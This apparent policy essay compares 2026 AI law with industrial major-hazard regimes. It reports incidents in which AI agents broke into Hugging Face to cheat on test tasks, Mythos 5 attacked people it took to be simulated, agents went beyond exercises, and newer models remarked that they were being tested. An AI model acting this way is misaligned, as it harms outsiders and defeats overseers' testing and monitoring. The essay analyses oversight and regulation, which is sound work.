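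The AI incidents are weakest on visceral impact. Most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face, and it was soon working normally. Seveso and Longford killed few people or none, but they led to major-hazard regimes because they disrupted so many lives. An AI incident that closed a city's hospitals or stopped card payments for a week might have a similar effect.

Attribution went better than Elmore's story of the misdiagnosed hospital deaths would suggest. The companies and the institute had detailed records of what the agents did, and often of their reasoning. But the public learned whose models had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI chose to say so. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident.

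People can also agree on what an AI did and still disagree about what it means. In both July incidents the testers had switched off safeguards, and OpenAI later found that its normal product settings could make this kind of behaviour more than 100 times less common. Anyone who wants to dismiss the incidents can therefore blame the test conditions, much as a British official in 1980 could dismiss the *Kielland* accident as a structural failure. But companies have to test what their models can do without safeguards, so these conditions will recur with more capable models.

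Another possible excuse is that Mythos 5 took the people it targeted for part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the exercise. They found that the model often did reason this way, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The excuse is a poor one because a model that can wrongly convince itself that its victims are imaginary is also dangerous outside a test.

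### What companies and governments did next

The companies reacted first. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also told staff who receive the most severe type of alert to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A major-hazard regulator has a similar power to stop work, but OpenAI holds this power over itself and can give it up at any time.

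Anthropic called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development in a way others could verify. One academic, quoted in the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, welcomed this but thought a company would struggle to do it alone, and wanted independent scrutiny of training in return. The UK institute now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in exercises of this type.

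The first response in Washington was mostly argument. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the national-security think tank CNAS, appeared six days after OpenAI's announcement and described the breach as a shift from theory to reality. By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to the newsletter Transformer, and none had become law. It is hard to say how much the incidents influenced them. One draft would make developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders without anyone intending it, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face.

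The European Commission got further. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Like the American agency that regulates pipelines, the Commission could act under existing law, though some lawyers doubt that its powers extend to research.

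It is too early to say the July incidents failed as a warning, because less than five months have passed since then. The American drug law came about eight months after the elixir deaths, and Britain's first major-hazard regulations came eight years after Flixborough.

### Whether public concern can replace a disaster

AI has far more of the public's attention than the American drug bill had in the 1930s. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

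The views people give pollsters may not change how they vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale, they talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's analysis of the results found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests, but found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well. Transformer judged strong AI legislation to be much more likely than before, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

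If voters care most about chatbots and electricity bills, the first AI laws will probably address those issues. A popular AI bill could still include part of a major-hazard regime, such as a requirement for safety cases for frontier models, if someone has drafted the section and few legislators object to it. The American clean-air bill of 1990 included rules on chemical accidents in much the same way.

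Near misses have only sometimes created pressure for change. The warnings at Ladbroke Grove and the chemical-tank scare in Los Angeles changed little, but the Bravo blowout helped change offshore regulation in Norway, where regulators already had the authority to act.

Near misses and public concern can probably prompt an agency that already has the power it needs, as in Europe, to act without a disaster. In places like the United States, where a legislature would first have to create that power, an election or a suitable bill is likely to matter more than another incident in a test.

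### Whether people get used to incidents

*Will there be warning shots?* argues that repetition makes incidents less alarming. People used to say that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs then did both in laboratory experiments, but few people were alarmed, because the experiments were contrived and the attempts failed. On this view, a slightly more competent attempt will not be news either, and by the time one succeeds it will be too late to react.

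Some evidence for this comes from inside the organisations that ought to be most alert. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the breach looked from outside like a big warning shot, but that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". The UK institute admitted that it had judged internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. Neither organisation was indifferent to safety, but each had seen enough harmless test runs to expect the next one to be harmless too.

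Governments do not seem to have grown used to the incidents yet. The Commission's interest increased during the autumn, while companies were disclosing more cases. Repetition can also make a problem harder to dismiss. After Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute had all reported something similar, nobody could blame a single careless company. A better test will come when another model breaks into a real company's systems. If regulators then ask fewer questions than they did in 2026, the pessimists will have been right that governments get used to incidents.

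### What several small accidents can teach

A government that writes rules after a single disaster tends to write them for that disaster. If the Hugging Face breach had been the only AI incident of 2026, the obvious rule would have been to isolate test environments properly from the internet. That rule would also have helped in Anthropic's cases, where the connection was a mistake, but it would not have covered the UK incident, where the institute had allowed internet access on purpose. Monitoring agents while they work would have helped in all of these incidents. OpenAI calculated that if its current monitoring system had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

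Comparing incidents also helps separate causes from coincidences. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. At the UK institute, faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the exercise without going beyond it. Two organisations working separately had found that models are more likely to break rules when a task seems impossible. The institute noted that this was only part of the explanation, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Still, a regulator could reasonably require companies to check that a task is solvable and to train models to stop when it isn't.

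Investigators can also repeat an AI incident, which they can't do with an explosion at a chemical plant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as nine runs out of 43, or about 21%. If Anthropic changed the model and the next 43 runs were all clean, the change would almost certainly have made a difference, because at the old rate the chance of 43 clean runs is about 1 in 24,000 (34/43 to the power 43). The true odds are less extreme because the runs were not fully independent, as some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Thirty years without a disaster at a chemical plant is much weaker evidence than 43 clean runs would be.

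A bigger problem, which does not arise when inspecting a pressure vessel, is that a model may behave well because it detects the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in replays of the exercise, newer Claude models attacked less often but were also more likely to remark that they were being tested.

Small accidents can also fail to warn of a disaster because they have different causes, as with the minor injuries that BP counted before the Texas City explosion. The 2026 incidents are more like the gas leaks that HSE counts on North Sea platforms, because a harmless one and a disastrous one can start the same way. A model that breaks into a company to cheat on a test is already doing something harmful that nobody asked for, and the damage depends on what it can reach. It is much less certain that a far more capable model would fail in the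 same way.

Incidents cannot warn a regulator who never hears about them. The NRC had reports of stuck valves before Three Mile Island and did not connect them, but AI regulators may not receive incident reports at all. Booth notes that the disclosure laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature's original version would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and that the final version did not because of lobbying by companies including OpenAI.

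## How far AI law in December 2026 amounts to a major-hazard regime

California and New York passed their disclosure laws, and the European Union passed its much broader AI Act, before any AI catastrophe. A law requiring safety cases, backed by a power to stop the activity, would refute the disaster-first view, but a disclosure law is not enough. The AI Act comes fairly close to being a safety-case law of this kind. The two state laws do not, and the bills in Congress that would go further have not passed.

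### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Like the ten-tonne threshold for chlorine, this is crude, but both the developer and the regulator can check it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

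A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so notification can come while the model is still in training. The company must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then.

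The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show that it meets its duties some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer, and Meta refused.

Companies that sign the code send two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One is a framework describing how the company manages risk in general. The other is a report on each new model, which amounts to a safety case. In it, the company must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold.

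Nobody has to accept the report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 working days later. Millions of people could be using a model before any official has read the argument for releasing it. A new upper-tier chemical site, by contrast, has to wait for the regulator's conclusions.

The Commission's main powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary by examining the source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act has no programme of planned inspections like HSE's. The Commission evaluates a model when the company's documents leave it unsure whether the company has complied, or when it has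 reason to investigate a systemic risk. A recall order would also achieve little for an open-weight model.

The largest gap is the uncertainty over whether the Act covers models before release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which suggests that the duties apply before it goes on the market. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Chemical law would have a similar gap if it covered the sale of chlorine but left unclear whether it covered storage. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and those investigations may settle how far its powers extend.

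Staffing is harder to judge. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office employed more than 125 people, but many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy.

Even so, the Act counts against the view that a disaster must come first. It is binding, requires companies to assess and control the risk of very large harm, and lets the Commission take a model off the market, although no AI disaster has happened anywhere. The detailed safety case rests on a voluntary code, but that is a fairly weak objection because a company outside the code still has to satisfy the Commission. The Commission has not yet ordered anyone to withdraw a model, however, which is a good reason to wait before calling the regime a working one.

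### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. If companies learn to build equally dangerous models below that computing threshold, the law will not cover those models.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four duties:

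- A large developer publishes a framework on its website explaining how it manages catastrophic risk.
- It publishes a report before it makes a new frontier model available to others.
- It sends assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services. According to the official digest published by CalMatters, these are summaries, and they concern the company's internal use of its own models.
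- It reports critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days.

The duty about internal use is useful because it covers the period before release, where the EU's law is uncertain. But the Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires. It must review incident reports, but it does not have to assess whether a company's framework is adequate. No official can refuse permission to train or release a model, or order a company to withdraw one.

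A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and it is negligible for the biggest ones.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the approach as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but an operator who can choose which promises the law will enforce is much less constrained than one whose regulator sets the standard.

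The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe. One part requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that did not want to report a near miss could dispute nearly every term in that part.

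New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law closely follows California's and drops the ban on risky releases. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

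The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, much faster than in California, and large developers will have to file a disclosure statement. Unlike California, New York is also creating a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Bank regulators are used to reading confidential documents that companies are reluctant to share. The office will not be able to stop a release, but it could learn a good deal about how companies decide whether to release a model.

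### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a company has to wait for an answer.

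The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the mildest. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, and an earlier version had Republican co-sponsors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, praised that version. It would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised bill drops the override of state laws, and its main Republican co-sponsor has not formally joined it.

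The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, though independent organisations would again do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, American companies already seek some sort of official agreement before a release, though no statute requires it. The Atomic Energy Commission once controlled a college's reactor in much the same way, but it owned the uranium, whereas an informal understanding about AI lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

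The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs to a model's development, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. No chemical regulator has a comparable power, because the hazard at a chemical plant does not increase by itself.

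Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. All three proposals lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

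Companies are also writing proposals. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. By his account, it would have displaced much state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. He thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

The table grades each law and bill against the seven functions of a major-hazard regime. "Enacted" means signed but not yet in force. A dash marks a function that Hashim and colleagues do not mention in their comparison of the bills.

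| Function | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | In force | In force | Enacted | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Notification | In force | Partly in force | Enacted | – | Proposed | – |
| Operator's safety case | Mostly in force | Partly in force | Partly enacted | – | – | – |
| Acceptance before operation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proposed | Partly proposed |
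| Inspection and power to stop | Mostly in force | Absent | Absent | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Incident reporting | In force | In force | Enacted | – | – | – |
| Emergency planning | Absent | Absent | Absent | – | – | – |

The "partly" grades involve some judgement. California's framework and risk summaries contain much of what a safety case would, but the company does not have to convince anyone. The SAFE AI Act would let the government test a model and block it, which is not quite the same as requiring the company to wait for approval.

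The state laws require a company to say how it would respond to a critical incident, but they do not require anyone outside the company to have an emergency plan. A chemical works has to help its local council prepare for an explosion, so supporters of resilience could reasonably ask why none of these laws gives hospitals or power companies a role.

### What prompted each law

None of these laws was a response to a defining disaster. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU "scrambled" to add some, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding rules for these models with self-regulation. By then the rest of the bill was nearly finished, and the negotiators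 wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections. The rules for general-purpose models therefore passed as part of a larger bill, much as Britain's railway rules and America's chemical-accident rules did.

California's SB 53 is a weaker version of an earlier bill. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency, and SB 53 followed in September 2025.

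New York then gave up a stronger bill and largely copied California's law. Queensland's oil companies had wanted the same rules as Victoria's for convenience, and AI companies have similar reasons to want one set of rules in several states. But the Victorian regime that Queensland copied was strong.

The three bills in Congress have a more recent origin. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national-security worries about AI, but their statements then shifted noticeably, even though nobody had been hurt. The closest industrial parallel is probably the Brookhaven study of reactor accidents, which gave officials a concrete idea of what an accident might do before one happened.

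The summer's near misses added to the pressure. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders, citing the "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblower accounts. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), a signatory, the coalition argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

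The White House preferred an agreement, and in September it signed one with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX. In early December the companies accepted deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January minimum internal standards for those controls. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Still, all six companies agreed to outside auditors within months of the first incidents, which is fast by the standards of chemical law.

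So far the United States has largely done what the disaster-first view predicts, with disclosure laws in two states and drafts in Congress. Europe has passed binding rules, which that view does not predict. European governments may have had less industry of their own to protect, since most of the largest AI developers are American. But the rules passed even though France had Mistral and tried to protect it.

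### METR's review of a risk report

Requiring safety cases would achieve little if nobody could tell a good one from a bad one. Researchers were adapting the method from other industries to AI by 2024, and at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Of the long documents available by 2026, the most instructive is a risk report that Anthropic published that August, because outsiders reviewed it and gave frank opinions.

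Anthropic's risk report for February to July 2026 runs to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the report. Anthropic also disclosed that a filter related to chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

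Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment that is pervasive but undetected is very unlikely. It bases this last claim on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour, the particular training its models had, and tests of their alignment. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch most of what remained.

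Anthropic's argument relies on layers of protection, as chemical engineering does, in which a second barrier is supposed to work if the first fails. But one fact could defeat several layers together. If a model can tell when it is being tested, both the alignment tests and the tests for hidden abilities are weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment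 training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

It is worrying when a model passes only because it is not yet capable of serious harm, since AI companies are trying to make their models more capable. A chemical site can similarly be safe because its barriers are good or because its tanks are nearly empty. An inspector who found only nearly empty tanks would want to know whether the site would stay safe once they were filled.

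The reviewers could not establish that the models were free of dangerous misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They worked from the company's internal report alone, without access to its staff or systems, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

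The internal version of the report included examples that the public one omitted, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such omissions matter for laws like California's, which rely heavily on publication and allow companies to redact trade secrets and security details.

METR had better access for its next assessment, in November, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A companion METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators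 found most informative. That concern is legitimate, and arguably a safety concern too, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for conclusions that METR itself considered uncertain. A regulator could read the same evidence in confidence and act on it.

Outside review seems to improve these documents. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But no outside reviewer can require a developer to make changes. If HSE found an offshore safety case far from adequate, it would withhold acceptance and the platform could not operate. METR published its opinion, and Anthropic's models stayed on sale.

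Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for acceptance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned to do well on those tests in training.

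She is probably right about the science, but the AEC knew little more when it began licensing reactors on expert judgement. Its worse failure was overruling that judgement at Lagoona Beach. An AI regulator with no agreed measurements could still refuse an argument that its own experts found inadequate. It would sometimes accept bad arguments and reject good ones, and companies would have good reason to complain about some of these mistakes.

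It would also need enough experts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one blueprint for approval before release, warned that such a requirement would be only as effective as the agency's ability to keep up with every new model. It added that with about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. Britain has far more major hazard sites than that, although none changes as quickly as a frontier model.

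### Whether disclosure is a first step

Sceptics can argue that the American laws are little more than notification rules. A company tells the state what it has and how it manages the danger. Readers may learn something useful from the published documents, but the company can carry on without anyone having to judge its safety measures adequate.

Supporters can reasonably reply that British chemical law also began with notification, and that the duty to write safety reports followed two years later without another disaster in Britain. A government has to know which companies it is regulating before it can demand more of them, and officials learn what to ask for next by reading the first documents. New York's new office might develop the same way.

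The comparison omits the enforcement powers HSE already had when the first notifications arrived. Under a general workplace safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, its inspectors could enter any of those sites and issue a notice prohibiting dangerous work. Inspectors could use the notifications to find where those powers were needed. The California Office of Emergency Services has no such power over an AI company, so if a report alarmed it, it could do little except pass the report on.

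Britain's notification requirement was also the first part of a published plan, and HSE was already working on the next part. In California and New York, a stronger bill came first and the governor cut it back. American chemical law may be the closer precedent, since it required disclosure first and added duties to control the hazard only after the Phillips explosion.

Congress could still supply the missing part without replacing the state laws, since none of the three bills would override those that are stronger. One section of the Great American AI Act would be worth keeping for this purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Act's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so companies would have had to report some near misses that the state laws let them leave unreported. The definition left out cases in which a model deceives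 its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include and a regulator would also want to hear about.

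## How long regimes take, and what can be prepared in advance

Even if Congress passed one of its three AI bills early in 2027, it could be years before a regulator had assessed every company's safety case. As a rough guide, the table below covers the regimes that followed Flixborough, Piper Alpha and Longford, and shows the time from each accident until the regulator had dealt with the first safety case from every existing site.

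| Stage | Flixborough | Piper Alpha | Longford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 June 1974 | 6 July 1988 | 25 September 1998 |
| First binding rules of the new regime | Notification, 1982; safety reports, December 1984 | In force 31 May 1993 | July 2000 |
| Existing sites' safety cases due | 8 July 1989 | November 1993 | 30 June 2002 |
| First assessments complete | Unclear, probably after May 1991 | End of November 1995 (legal deadline) | End of June 2003 |
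| Total | More than 15 years | 7 years 5 months | 4 years 9 months |

People who worked on these regimes sometimes give other dates. Allison says the offshore rules came into force in November 1992, but *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* set the date as 31 May 1993. In December 1984 Barrell expected the chemical plants' safety reports by 1 January 1989, six months before the eventual deadline. HSE was probably still working through those reports in May 1991, when an MP asked how many operators were waiting for a letter confirming that theirs had been examined (Hansard, 1991).

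### Where the time went

Each delay had four parts, although hiring overlapped with the others.

| Part of the delay | Flixborough | Piper Alpha | Longford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to require | About 2 years, until the expert committee's first report | 2 years 4 months, until the Cullen report | About 9 months, until the Royal Commission's report |
| Passing the law | About 8 years, including European negotiations | 2 years 6 months | About 1 year |
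| Hiring and training assessors | Specialist unit from 1979 | Mostly 1991–94 | Finished in late 2000 |
| Writing and assessing the first safety cases | More than 4½ years | 2½ years | 3 years |

Deciding and legislating took ten and a half years after Flixborough, almost five after Piper Alpha and 21 months after Longford. This order is what one would expect if having a draft saves time. Britain had to invent the safety report after Flixborough, but Cullen could adapt the onshore version after Piper Alpha, and Victoria had a national standard ready to turn into law after Longford. Victoria also had only about 50 sites to regulate and a public that had just gone without gas, so the draft doesn't fully explain its speed.

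The draft helped much less with the last part, which took Victoria slightly longer than it took HSE offshore. Operators had to study their own plants, and the regulator had to work out what a good safety case looked like. According to Cooke and Sheers, Victoria's regulator published a draft of its assessment method only a year before the deadline, too late to help operators write their safety cases. Cooke and Sheers also thought much of the other guidance should have come out a year earlier.

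A regulator could do some of this work before there is a law. HSE sped up its offshore assessments by having each operator submit one example safety case first, which settled the general issues for that operator's other platforms. Victoria ran pilot assessments on parts of unfinished safety cases, which trained both its own staff and the operators. An AI regulator could try both methods with companies that volunteer.

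Some duties can also start earlier than others. Under the timetable Barrell described, chemical plants needed an emergency plan for the site by April 1985 and had to inform their neighbours by January 1986, years before they had to submit a safety report.

An AI regulator would finish its first round of safety case assessments quickly because there are so few frontier companies. Assessing a large site in Victoria took up to 800 hours, about two weeks' work for eleven people. But an AI company may need a new safety case for every major model.

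### How these delays compare with the pace of AI

Victoria's regime was the fastest of the three, at 4 years 9 months. To finish its first assessments by December 2026 at that speed, a government would have had to start in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It would have largely designed its rules before most people had used a chatbot.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November it reported a new record of 174, above the trend. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by about 42 points in three years, the time Victoria spent writing and assessing safety cases. In the capability scores quoted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o is 22 points below its o3, a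 much stronger reasoning model released about a year later. Those scores come from Anthropic, so their scale may not exactly match Epoch's.

In its November 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of how soon advanced AI will arrive. The forecasters who wrote it all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They may well be wrong, and having just moved their dates this far, they could move them back. But if they are roughly right, a regime prompted by an accident in 2027 and built at Victoria's pace would be complete in about 2032, several years too late.

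The delays matter even under forecasts of slower AI progress, because newer models usually overtake a frontier model in less than three years. A regulator working at Victoria's pace would be assessing models that companies had already replaced.

### What a government can do before an accident

An enabling law lets later ministers make regulations without passing a new act, which is the slowest step. British ministers used the 1974 Act to regulate gene-splicing laboratories in 1978, and *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, which replaced the 1992 rules, cite it as one of their sources of authority. The 2005 regulations are dated 9 November and took effect the following April, although the government had to consult before making them. The known weakness is that ministers may never use such a power, as happened with the power to make companies publish accident figures.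 Congress tried to prevent this in 1990 by giving EPA a deadline for its chemical-accident rule, but EPA missed it by two and a half years.

A column in The Progressive calls for AI legislation "on the shelf", ready to pass when it becomes politically possible, and for legal authority, set up in advance, to shut down a dangerous system. The shutdown authority is much more valuable, because a prepared bill still needs a majority, and in a fast-moving emergency the vote could come too late.

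A drafted standard is cheaper and easier to agree on, because it binds nobody. Australia's 1996 standard helped Victoria act quickly after Longford, but it had not protected the workers there, and New South Wales took almost twelve years to turn it into law. An AI standard would also go out of date much faster than one for gas plants. Somebody would have to keep revising it for years with no guarantee that any government would adopt it.

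A standing expert committee could do that work. Lord Robens and his colleagues proposed a similar one in 1972. If the government had appointed it then instead of after Flixborough, Britain might have avoided most of the two-year wait for its first report. Governments can ignore such committees, as the Atomic Energy Commission did over the reactor near Detroit. Requiring the committee to publish its advice, as Congress did in 1957, would at least make the advice embarrassing to ignore.

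Early notification lets a government learn whom it will have to regulate. Once operators had notified HSE under the 1982 regulations, HSE could tell councils and emergency services where the dangerous sites were. The weakness of early notification is that its usefulness depends on where the threshold for notifying is set.

An AI threshold can become obsolete because companies keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing, whereas a tonne of chlorine is as dangerous as it was in 1984. California's law starts to apply at 10²⁶ training operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than that to train, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. An AI register therefore needs a regulator who can add models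 below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

Training inspectors early has a good precedent. HSE set up its Major Hazards Assessment Unit in 1979, five years before the safety-report rules. The staff learned by advising councils on whether to allow houses near chemical plants. HSE first used a blanket safety distance, then moved towards estimating how likely each accident was as councils and the public criticised its advice. It also paid the Atomic Energy Authority some £730,000 a year for about 17 person-years of specialist work. Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position now, since it tests frontier models but has no power over the companies that make them.

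The main weakness of this approach is that few people have the skills, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can. Victoria had trouble finding assessors even though most other states were not yet looking for any. Evaluators also need access to learn the job. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed outside evaluators with about the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. If that happens, a future regulator will have some experienced people to hire.

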